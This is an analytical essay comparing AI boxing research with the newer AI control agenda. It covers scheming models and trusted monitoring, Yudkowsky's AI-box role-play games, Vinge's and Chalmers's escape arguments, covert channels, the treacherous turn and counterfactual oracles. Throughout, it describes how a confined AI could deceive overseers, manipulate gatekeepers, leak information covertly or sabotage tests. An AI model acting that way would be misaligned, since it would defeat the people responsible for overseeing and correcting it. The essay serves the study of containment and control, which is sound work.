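# AI control research as a revival of AI boxing, and the money and staff it has received

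## What boxing and AI control are

AI boxing, sometimes called containment or confinement, is the proposal to keep a dangerous artificial intelligence safe by limiting what it can reach and how it can affect anything outside its confines. AI control is a research agenda that Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger named in a 2023 paper. Researchers in this field look for, and experimentally test, measures that prevent serious harm even if an AI has bad aims and is trying to defeat those measures.

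Boxing and AI control both start with an AI that nobody can vouch for, and both rely on the safeguards around it for safety. Whether control revives boxing depends on what "revives" means and on what each approach requires of the people running the AI.

### A computer that answers typed questions

Suppose a company has built an AI that may be cleverer than its staff, and nobody there knows the AI's goals. The staff install it on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection. An operator types a question and reads the answer on the screen. A boxed AI that may only answer questions is called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed and criticised various ways of controlling one.

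An AI with no network connection cannot copy itself to another machine or email anyone, but it also cannot look up this morning's prices or repair a program on the company's servers. People have to bring it data and act on its recommendations. This is tolerable for a system that only answers questions, but a system built to carry out tasks loses most of its usefulness.

The answers themselves remain a way out, since the AI might persuade or trick the operator who reads them. So the staff tighten the box and let the AI reply only by picking from a few fixed options. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, accept that this would stop an AI from talking its way out, and say that it would also make the AI far less useful and much harder to study. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.)

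A boxed AI that can only choose among four options conveys two bits of information per answer. Five such answers can single out one chemical compound from a list of 1,024, so the AI could still help a chemist who already had the list. It could not suggest a compound missing from the list, explain its choice, or write out the procedure for making the compound. A page of ordinary text carries thousands of bits, and most of what people would want from a very capable AI takes at least a page.

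The staff could go further and wipe the machine after every session. The AI then could not leave notes for its later self, but it also could not work on a problem for longer than one session.

The safety-usefulness trade-off is the amount of useful work lost for each reduction in risk. If a measure lowers the chance of serious harm from p₀ to p₁ and the useful output from U₀ to U₁, the trade-off is (U₀ − U₁) / (p₀ − p₁). For example, a hypothetical check that reduces output by a tenth and lowers the risk from 4% to 2% loses 5% of output per percentage point of risk removed. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so a developer choosing between two safeguards has to guess at this ratio.

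Some safeguards impose almost no burden. Babcock and his co-authors classify safeguards as light, medium or heavy. A light one is about as much trouble as using a software library, while a heavy one severely hinders the AI's performance, development or use. Putting the off-switch within someone's reach is among the lightest. Making every run reproducible even helps the developers, who can then study a fault by repeating it. So the rule that a safer box is less useful applies mainly to restrictions on what the AI can receive, output and act on.

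A burdensome safety measure can also provide less protection than intended. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers working on a computer with no network may create unintended connections to get around the technical problems this inconvenience causes.

The same authors thought that the measures earlier writers had proposed were too burdensome for competitive AI projects to adopt. That worry remained in April 2026, when the opening talk at a conference on AI control raised the hypothesis that the field is limited by how much capability AI companies will give up for safety, not by a lack of safety techniques. *ControlConf 2026* (2026) reports the talk. It was published by FAR.AI, a research non-profit that hosted the conference with Redwood Research, where much of the control agenda began.

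### Alignment, scheming and trust

Alignment means making the aims of a model (a trained AI system) match what its developers or users intend. A model can be misaligned without being hostile. For example, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls AIs "fitness seekers" if their main aim is to score well on the task in front of them. Such a model might do sloppy work wherever nobody can easily check.

A scheming model is a worse case, because it hides its misaligned aims and behaves well only while that serves them. When it passes its tests, it therefore looks the same to its developer as an aligned model would. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which Redwood Research published in January 2024, was the first long public defence of the control agenda. It predicts that a scheming model would also sabotage the experiments that might expose it.

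They describe two lines of defence. Alignment, in their narrow sense, ensures that the models are not scheming. Control ensures that the developer stays safe even if they are, because the models cannot subvert the safety measures. A catastrophe then requires both defences to fail. If a is the chance that a model is scheming, and c is the chance that a scheming model gets past the safeguards and causes a catastrophe, the risk from scheming is a × c. If a is 20% and c is 10%, the risk is 2%, and halving either one halves the risk.

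The number c describes a model that is trying to defeat a safety measure. Control researchers therefore ask whether the measure would still work against such a model. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the question is what to do once alignment has failed: "how can we mitigate harm anyway?"

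The control question is whether a safeguard would still work if the AI tried to defeat it. In the locked room, a log file that the AI can edit fails this test, and so does a daily report in which the AI describes its own intentions. The off-switch passes if the AI can neither disable it nor talk the staff out of using it. Keeping the computer off the network passes as long as nobody plugs in a cable.

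All of these answers depend on what the AI is able to do (its capability), rather than on what it wants or tends to do (its propensity). Control researchers count this as their main advantage. A schemer can fake its propensities indefinitely, but testers can find out whether safety measures hold by attacking them. They do this in a control evaluation, where they assume that the model is working against them. A developer can then use the results in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

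The claim is only that a model's capabilities are easier to establish than its goals. Measuring capabilities still has problems, since a model might hide them too.

"Trusted" and "untrusted" also refer to ability here. A trusted model is one that its developer judges too weak to scheme successfully, and an untrusted model is one capable enough that it might. In early 2024, Redwood Research gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from the previous year, as an example of a model not capable enough to be a plausible schemer. An untrusted model may be well aligned, but its developer has no way to show it. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model checks the work of an untrusted one, with some human review. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement, includes this arrangement among the frontiers of research on overseeing AI.

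Under a control scheme, the company lets the AI out of the locked room and gives it the code and tools its job requires. A weaker model monitors the AI's actions and passes anything suspicious to a person, and the company blocks the AI's access to a few especially sensitive servers. Safety still comes before usefulness, a priority that *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a forum post on the agenda, makes explicit. But the company leaves many channels open and spends its effort on watching them.

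The example of the sensitive servers shows that boxing and control overlap. Redwood Research counts limits on an AI's access and information as control techniques. A box can therefore be a control measure if the developer will accept its drawbacks and it would still work against an AI trying to subvert it.

"Control" also has a wider meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word for tools that make a finished system behave as desired, often through monitoring and intervention. The field of AI control is narrower because it assumes the system may be working against those tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the field as designing and evaluating safety measures that are robust to intentional subversion by AI systems.

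### What "revival" could mean

Calling AI control a revival of boxing could mean that it has the same aim, uses the same methods, or developed from the older work, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Boxing and AI control share an aim if both groups of researchers want safety that does not depend on the AI's good will. Babcock and his co-authors wanted a container in which developers could safely test AIs with unknown motivations. Researchers at Redwood Research want useful work from models that may be scheming. These goals are close but not the same, because someone testing an AI can accept a much tighter box than a company that needs the AI's output every day.

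The claim about methods is true if control relies on the same measures as boxing, namely isolation, narrow channels, and tripwires (automatic checks that shut the system down). The terms are slightly misleading, because the boxing literature also covered measures beyond confinement. The 2016 container paper recommended intrusion detection, logs that the AI could not falsify, and mock exercises in which a security researcher takes the AI's place and tries to get out. Google DeepMind (2026) still includes sandboxing (running software in a restricted environment), but treats it as ordinary computer security, listing it among the traditional safeguards that underlie its control measures.

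Showing that AI control descends from boxing takes historical evidence, such as citations, acknowledgements, people who worked on both, or authors who say where they got the idea. Similarity is not enough, because boxing and control could each have borrowed from computer security. Shah told Fortune that his team borrows a lot from security, a field that already deals with employees who might be malicious. The 2024 essay compares a scheming model to a compromised employee, and the 2016 paper treats containment as a special case of handling untrusted code.

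Redwood Research concedes that people worried about AI takeover had already considered and rejected arguments that sound like its own. This shows that Redwood knew of a predecessor, but not that it built on one.

If control shares boxing's aim but uses mostly new methods and has no documented link to boxing research, "rediscovery" would be a better word than "revival".

### From the 1970s to 2026

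- 1973: the computer scientist Butler Lampson describes the "confinement problem", that of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argues that confining a superhuman AI is impractical.
- 2002: Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, plays a boxed AI and talks people playing its gatekeeper into letting him out.
- 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom publish their analysis of oracles.
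- 2016: Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set out what a container for AGI must do.
- 2018: Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), cover boxing in a short passage under the heading "Other".
- 2023: Greenblatt and his co-authors name AI control and try it out in a simple programming setting.
- 2024: Redwood Research urges AI companies to adopt it.
- 2025: the first Singapore Consensus includes it among research priorities.
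- 2026: Google DeepMind publishes an AI Control Roadmap for the AI agents it uses internally.

In a 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues wrote that keeping a highly intelligent AGI in its box may be infeasible, but that boxing may still be useful for constraining more limited AGIs. Redwood Research later made its case for control for roughly that more limited group. It focused on the first AIs that are really useful for reducing the risk from their successors, and said explicitly that control will not work for arbitrarily powerful AIs.

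### Why staff and money matter

An idea can return to papers, conference programmes and company roadmaps while very few people work on it. FAR.AI says that in early 2025 control research still consisted mostly of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at UK AISI and the AI company Anthropic. A year later, 200 people came to its conference. The turnout is a real sign of interest, but the figure comes from FAR.AI, a host of the event, and someone who attends for two days may spend the rest of the year on something else.

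Research staff are better counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two people who each spend half their working time on control count as one. Staff time and grants also show what an organisation was willing to give up, since the same time and money could have gone to other work. Redwood Research said in 2024 that control deserved a level of investment at least similar to that of alignment, and we can't tell from the number of papers whether it got that.

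Funding for control is hard to count because labels don't reliably match the content of the research. The Alignment Project is a British government grant programme, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets it two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. The first is effectively control research, so sorting grants by title would count the whole programme as alignment and understate the funding for control. Using the broad definition of control in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would overstate it by including a good deal of ordinary monitoring.

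## Why boxing fell out of favour

Critics had argued against boxing for 25 years by the time Everitt and colleagues gave it only a short passage in their 2018 review. Nobody had a superhuman AI to confine, so the critics had to reason about what one might do, mostly in essays and thought experiments and, in one case, through a series of chat games.

### Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

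Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he says, the readers could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The argument depends on three premises: the AI thinks much faster than people, it can send them advice, and they will act on some of that advice without foreseeing that it will help the AI escape.

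At this ratio, a master who takes one minute to type a question gives the prisoner almost two years to prepare for it. Vinge guessed that such a machine would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it about 57,000 years of thought.

More time to think doesn't give the prisoner more information, though. At one reply a minute, it would get about 30,000 replies in those 57,000 years, and it would have no faster way to learn how its masters react, so even a plan developed over a very long time could rest on a wrong guess about them. The masters could also refuse any advice they can't check. They would lose some of the benefit, but the prisoner couldn't escape in the way Vinge describes. Vinge says there is "little doubt" that the prisoner would succeed, but he relies mostly on the analogy to persuade the reader.

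Vinge regarded speed as the weaker form of superhumanity. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. The stronger form would be a mind that surpassed ours as ours surpasses a dog's, so the prisoner analogy understates the threat he had in mind.

He had a separate objection to building rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted version, so competition between people would favour the dangerous one. The same objection applies to a box, and it doesn't require a superhuman AI, since a company can lose customers to a less cautious rival at any level of capability.

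### The AI-box role-plays

Vinge did not explain why the masters would take the fatal advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that people are not secure systems, and that an AI well beyond human intelligence could persuade its keeper to release it using only a text terminal. When some people replied that nothing anyone typed could make them release it, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

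*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a forum post by a later player, summarises the rules. Two people talk by text for two hours, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so a trick doesn't count. Real bribes and threats are forbidden. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including flat refusal, but must keep talking. Yudkowsky wrote these rules down only after his first two games, which had started with just a two-hour minimum and a promise of secrecy.

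He reported five games of his own:

| Game | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in the box | AI released |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in the box | AI released |
| Third | Not named | Gatekeeper's money, with offers in the thousands of dollars | AI released |
| Fourth | Not named | As in the third | AI not released |
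| Fifth | Not named | As in the third | AI not released |

The players agreed to reveal nothing except the result. Yudkowsky wanted to stop readers from saying that they would have acted differently, but the secrecy also stops anyone from checking what the gatekeepers thought they were deciding. A gatekeeper might release the AI because they believe a real gatekeeper should, or because they have lost interest in winning the game, and the two reasons have very different implications for a laboratory.

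Three releases in five games give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true release rate, and that assumes the games were a random sample, which they were not. Yudkowsky was the only persuader. At first he would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, while his last three opponents were mostly curious and had money to lose. He stopped after two defeats because he disliked how losing affected him, so the results influenced the number of games. He called the exercise "strictly anecdotal evidence".

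If Yudkowsky reported the results honestly, the games, though anecdotal, show that someone who has firmly resolved to keep the AI in may still let it out. McFadzean's case is stronger evidence of this, because he remained confident even though he knew that the previous gatekeeper had given in. The games can't show how often a trained employee would give in.

Other people have since played, with mixed results. One gatekeeper, who wrote the forum post, lost. Another won but became more confident that a skilled person playing the AI could win. Nobody has a full list of these games, and gatekeepers' losses may be reported more often than their wins because they are more surprising. Yudkowsky's rules included a request that players announce each game in advance, which would show which results were missing if everyone complied.

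It is also unclear whether a real AI would find it easier or harder to get out than a player does in the game. Yudkowsky's defenders point out that a human played the AI, so a much cleverer machine should do better. But a commenter in the forum discussion *AI box role plays* argued that a real gatekeeper should be harder to convince because the situation matters. Another replied that a real gatekeeper might open the box if the consequences of doing so looked better, whereas a player who only wants to win can ignore the consequences.

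I think the bigger problem is that the rules give one person sole power to let the AI out and require that person to keep talking to it.

A company could require several people to agree before anyone opens the box, or let staff walk away from a conversation. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them. His games are therefore evidence about a box that one person can open.

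### Chalmers's leakproof world

The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful case against boxing in 2010. He began in favour of it, proposing that developers create AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaves there, and decide whether it is benign before giving it access to ours. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of an earlier talk, lists his rules: use simulated worlds, allow no "red pills" (ways out, after the film *The Matrix*), give no external input, and go slowly.

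Chalmers then argued that a perfect version of this is impossible, or at least pointless. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them. At a minimum, they have to observe it.
2. Observing the AI lets information out of its world, and that information affects the observers.
3. So an AI from which no information leaks is also one from which nobody benefits.
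4. The people outside can give the AI more access, and they have reasons to, because many of its benefits depend on access.
5. A superintelligence that communicates with these people, or just knows enough about them, can work out what would make them grant it.
6. So a superintelligence that people can benefit from, and that wants to leave, almost certainly will.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but they rule out only a box that leaks nothing. An oracle that picks one of four options gives two-bit answers, which may be useful and are far short of an escape. "Leak" here can mean either that information reaches the people outside or that the AI itself gets out, and only step 5 connects the two.

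Chalmers supports step 5 by saying that a superintelligence could reverse-engineer human psychology, and he refers readers to Yudkowsky's games. But if a keeper is going to refuse, a perfect model of that keeper only lets the AI predict the refusal. Step 5 also requires a message that the AI can send and that would work on these particular keepers, under their particular rules. Such a message may well exist for most people, given a long enough conversation, but that is much less obvious for a keeper who sees two bits a day.

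Chalmers also considered blocking information in the other direction, so that the AI would know too little about people to manipulate them. Its keepers would have to avoid talking to it or letting it read human texts. Even then, he thought, a superintelligence might find hints about its designers in the way its world was built. An AI that knows nothing about people would also be of little help with their diseases or their laws. Today's language models don't meet this condition, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

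Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, asked in a piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) why people couldn't simply unplug the machines. Chalmers's paper gives a partial answer. If the simulated minds are conscious, switching them off would be a form of genocide, though their keepers could slow the simulation down. A more practical difficulty is that an off-switch helps only if somebody wants to use it, and according to step 5, the AI can influence what its keepers want.

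Chalmers still wrote that developers "should certainly design AI in virtual worlds". He thought boxing had better prospects for AI at or moderately above human level. If the AI behaved well, developers could remove the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication. He later responded in *The Singularity* to a symposium of 26 commentaries on the paper.

### Oracles and delay

An oracle lacks most of the secrecy Chalmers proposed. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit for AI, and that a system well above human level could do great damage if its goals were flawed. They conclude that even an oracle is hard to control.

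Armstrong lists three ways people remain vulnerable to an oracle: traps, social engineering, and becoming dependent on it. Dependence can develop without an escape or a hostile AI. After ten years of asking an oracle about every budget, a ministry may have nobody left who can recognise a bad answer.

Yet Armstrong also described oracles as strictly safer than AIs that can act freely, and recommended further precautions. The safety claim holds if people would use both systems in the same way, but it could fail if the box makes them careless, so that they build a more powerful AI than they otherwise would have dared to, or check its answers less. Armstrong kept working on the idea, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) moved on to formal designs.

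The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's puzzle as an engineering problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he set out to define the confinement problem formally, reviewed the shortcomings of existing solutions, and proposed a more secure protocol. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from the AI while people benefited from it.

In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. His pessimism is partly due to covert channels, which are routes for information that the designers neither intended nor anticipated. A designer can close every known channel and still not know whether others remain.

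The value of the time gained by boxing an AI depends on what other developers do. If a rival is six months behind and uses no box, the careful developer gains six months at most. For that time to be useful, researchers also need a permanent solution to work towards. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, called it misguided to limit the harm from AIs by constraining their behaviour, and proposed engineering systems around what humans value. Yampolskiy's two positions are compatible if he sees the box as a temporary measure and human values as the lasting solution.

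### Bostrom on capability control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Boxing is one form of capability control. The others are incentives (making the AI depend on rewards that people control), stunting (giving it inferior hardware or data) and tripwires.

Bostrom's best-known argument is against using a box to test whether an AI is safe to release. A scheming AI that is still too weak to resist its testers does best by behaving well until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom called this change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". Developers therefore can't rely on good behaviour inside the box to decide when to open it.

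This undermines Chalmers's plan to watch an AI before releasing it, at least if only its behaviour is watched, but it is no objection to keeping the AI boxed permanently. Against permanent boxing, Bostrom argued that people won't keep a superintelligence confined forever, so capability control is at best a temporary and auxiliary measure, and they will eventually need an AI with acceptable goals.

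The treacherous turn assumes an AI that plans far ahead and conceals its goals perfectly. A less capable schemer might misjudge its strength and act too early, or give itself away under questioning. The temporary nature of boxing is a serious defect only if the time is wasted. Confined AIs could do a few years of useful work on the problem of motivation that Bostrom wanted solved, an idea that control researchers later took up with weaker models in mind.

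### A superintelligence and a perfect box

Most of these arguments concern an AI far beyond human ability. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the sceptic concedes at the start that a sealed box "might work" for an AI less intelligent than humans. Chalmers was nearly certain about escape only in the case of superintelligence. Vinge's argument depends on his prisoner thinking a million times faster than its masters, since prisons usually hold people who lack that advantage.

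The critics also held boxing to a very high standard, and they had reason to for a superintelligence. If each session with a boxed AI carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 5% over 50 sessions and about 63% over 1,000. If a single escape is irreversible, a permanent box has to be almost perfect, while a box used for a few weeks of tests can be much less secure.

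The calculation assumes that the keepers never learn. If the AI were clumsy, they would notice its failed attempts and fix the weakness, so the chance of escape could fall from one session to the next. Bostrom's patient AI makes no failed attempts, and a superintelligence might get out in ways that nobody notices. Whether a leaky box is acceptable therefore depends on how capable the AI is, and none of these informal arguments establishes how capable is too capable. Computer scientists later looked for firmer limits in results about undecidability.

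Several authors who doubted that a box could hold a superintelligence still wanted one for other purposes. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) offered guidelines for container software for studying intelligent programs with some protection against leaks, manipulation and cyberattacks. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, acknowledged that people consider boxing a low-quality solution, but argued that, as an additional measure, it could stop some treacherous AIs. He modelled his many-layered box on safety engineering in the nuclear industry, where designers expect individual barriers to fail.

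Support for boxing may have been wider than the published arguments suggest. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's game, one participant backed boxing as a cheap precaution that would work better on modestly superintelligent systems. They said that almost everyone they had asked at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute agreed. This is one person's recollection of private conversations, but it fits what Chalmers, Armstrong and Yampolskiy wrote. Boxing lost its standing as a solution to superintelligence, but many of the people who rejected it as a solution would still have used a box.

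## What formal and design work on containment established

Vinge and Chalmers asked whether a superintelligence could get past the people confining it. Computer scientists had been working since the early 1970s on the more modest problem of how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass on the information it can access.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A company that runs its payroll through an outside firm's tax program risks that the firm built the program to send back the salary data. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can confine such a program so that it can transmit information only to the program that called it.

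Lampson allowed a confined program to crash because it tried to leak data, as long as the leak failed too. Computer scientists later stated the goal more exactly as "noninterference", which requires that outsiders see the same outputs whatever the secret data are. A program leaks if changing one employee's salary changes anything the outside firm can observe. By this standard, Chalmers's simulated world leaks as soon as anyone looks at it.

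The program could leak the data in obvious ways, such as storing them until its owner next calls it, writing them to a file in the owner's directory, or sending the owner a message. It could also leak them less obviously, through the bill. If the firm can charge any whole number of cents from $0.00 to $10.23, there are 1,024 possible bills, so each one can carry 10 bits about the payroll.

The program could also send a message by varying how heavily it uses the computer, while a second program on the same machine measures the slowdowns. This method is slow and noisy, but the sender can encode the message to survive the noise. At one bit per second, it would carry 86,400 bits a day, or about four pages of text.

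Lampson called this kind of route a covert channel. Long before Yampolskiy worried about covert channels in AI boxes, Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find all of them in even a moderately complex system. He listed the leaks he could think of and treated the list as complete only for the sake of argument.

The simplest safe rule is that a confined program keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. He proposed letting the program call others if the customer trusts them or they are confined too. The customer would also specify what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system would slow the program down if necessary to match these specifications. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. Restricting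 an oracle to a few fixed answers is a similar compromise.

Lampson's leaks require someone outside waiting for the data, and a boxed AI may have no such accomplice. The more important difference is that his rules don't protect the caller. A confined program may tell its caller anything, true or false, so an oracle can talk its operator into something harmful through the one channel that confinement leaves open. Lampson treated wrong answers as a separate danger and saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program.

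### The undecidability proof

No general method can certify, for every program, whether it is harmless. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied a classic result about computation to harm. It considered a hypothetical program, Harm, that takes the code of any program R and any input D and decides whether running R on D would harm people. Harm must always finish and always be right. A second program, Control, would run R if Harm returned "no" and block it if Harm returned "yes".

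The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program T and every input I, whether T will eventually stop or run forever. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, once T has stopped, runs a routine called HarmHumans. This routine harms people and takes a finite time.
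3. T can't harm anyone while it runs, because it only computes and has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and otherwise it never gets as far as HarmHumans.
4. Give Harm the code of HaltHarm, along with T and I. Nobody has to run HaltHarm. If Harm answers "yes", T stops. If Harm answers "no", T runs forever.
5. Harm can therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm does not exist.

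For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To judge this version of HaltHarm, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. It would also have to settle every other mathematical question that someone can put in this form.

Alfonseca and his co-authors extended their argument from programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program a computer can run, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They concluded that containment is incomputable.

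*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) made a narrower claim in its journal version than in the preprint five years earlier. The preprint called "such containment" impossible in principle, while the journal version referred to "total containment". The journal version added that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero.

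### Arbitrary programs and particular systems

The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but a developer with a boxed AI only needs to check one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares the result to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Particular statements can still be proved, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what their designers specified.

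Alfonseca and his co-authors had already argued that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. CSER answered that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. A machine can be good at medicine and economics without running every piece of code someone could write.

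The proof's definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires control to run every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. Without the first requirement, a box could succeed by running nothing. A more useful box would run only the programs its operators can show to be harmless. The theorem implies that such a box must sometimes refuse a harmless program, which makes it less useful to the developer, but it need never run a harmful one.

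The proof also needs the operation HarmHumans, which a box is meant to put out of reach. If no program inside a particular box could harm anyone, Harm could return "no" every time and be correct. That condition is plausible for a sealed computer that nobody looks at. For an oracle, somebody would first have to show that none of its possible answers is harmful, and computability theory doesn't settle that.

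Real computers also have finite memory, while Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accepted that no checker works for every AI, then looked at systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network is one such system because it does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. If the input is L bits long, a tester can in principle try all 2^L inputs and check each output against a rule for acceptable outputs.

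Testing every possible input is feasible only for tiny systems. For an input of 300 bits (less than 40 characters of text), the tester would have to try about 2 × 10^90 cases. Melo and colleagues therefore preferred a filter that checks each output as it appears and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless dummy. The filter does not have to predict anything, but someone still has to write the rule it applies, which they saw as the main practical difficulty.

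Their guarantee can also fail when a developer turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The loop may never end, and a rule that judges single outputs may miss harm that builds up over several. Limiting the number of steps prevents an endless loop, but the rule may still miss the cumulative harm.

The ambitiously titled journal version is *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). If a system always stops, somebody could check its alignment given enough time, but it may still be misaligned.

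In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that the limits are more serious than this. He grants that exhaustive search can settle the safety of one fixed, finite system, but the search may take impossibly long, as it would for chess, which is also finite. He also proves that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations.

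His main addition concerns AIs that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no general algorithm can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. In his view, certifying each new version separately doesn't solve this, because the new version is already acting by the time it is certified.

This objection is strong when an AI is free to modify itself while running. It is weaker when the developer keeps each new version switched off until testers have examined it. Each version is then another particular program, and the theorem doesn't rule out understanding it, though it may be far too complicated for the testers to understand. Gumbau Mezquita also says that his result does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. He counts boxing among the strategies that sacrifice something, such as the AI's freedom to change or the exactness of the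 guarantee.

The undecidability results show that a universal safety checker is impossible, and that anyone who wants a guarantee about a general-purpose AI has to accept restrictions on what it can do. They don't show that a particular AI will escape from a particular box. CSER added that real programs can be complex enough to have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle, and regarded this as a great potential source of risk.

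### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Another approach is to design the AI's task so that the AI gains nothing by escaping. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (first titled *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*), began with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers, but at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest reward by escaping, so an ordinary oracle will give the answer that frees it.

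Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any reason to answer well. Their "counterfactual oracle" gets around the problem by occasionally hiding an answer from people altogether, in what they call an erasure:

- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world, then scores the answer for accuracy and rewards the oracle.
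- If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators switch it off. Only then do they read the answer.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer and F is the quantity it has to predict, such as a share price in three months. I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means the oracle gets the best average score by stating its true expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)², the negative squared error.

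If p is the probability of an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is p times its expected score when nobody reads the answer. Suppose it thinks the share price in those cases is equally likely to be 100 or 120. An answer of 110 will be off by 10 either way and score −100. An answer of 100 will be right half the time and off by 20 otherwise, for an average of −200. If the oracle said 150 to frighten or excite its readers, it would average −1,700 and gain nothing, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

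So the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. This suits many warnings, since a ministry asking about a flood wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. Such a prediction is less helpful when the forecast itself changes the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The most profitable company made 25 if nobody read the prediction, or 70% of that plus 60% of the network's prediction if people did.

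The network was trained only on cases where its prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It therefore predicted 25 for the top company, which made 32.5 once the prediction was public. A published forecast of 43.75 would have come true, but the network's training did not reward finding it. An oracle trained to find self-fulfilling forecasts would in effect choose companies' profits, which is the kind of influence the design is meant to prevent.

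The design works only if the oracle cannot tamper with the scoring system or influence whether an erasure happens. It also requires that nobody put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise the first oracle might base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's answer, and the oracles could again influence events.

The design also makes the oracle considerably less useful. The operators lose every erased answer, and if p is 1%, they need about 100,000 questions for the oracle to learn from 1,000 scored answers. They can ask only about things an automatic system can measure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they need someone to test it in the erasure cases without ever seeing the oracle's answer. However, the answers can be any length, and the oracle can answer many questions at once.

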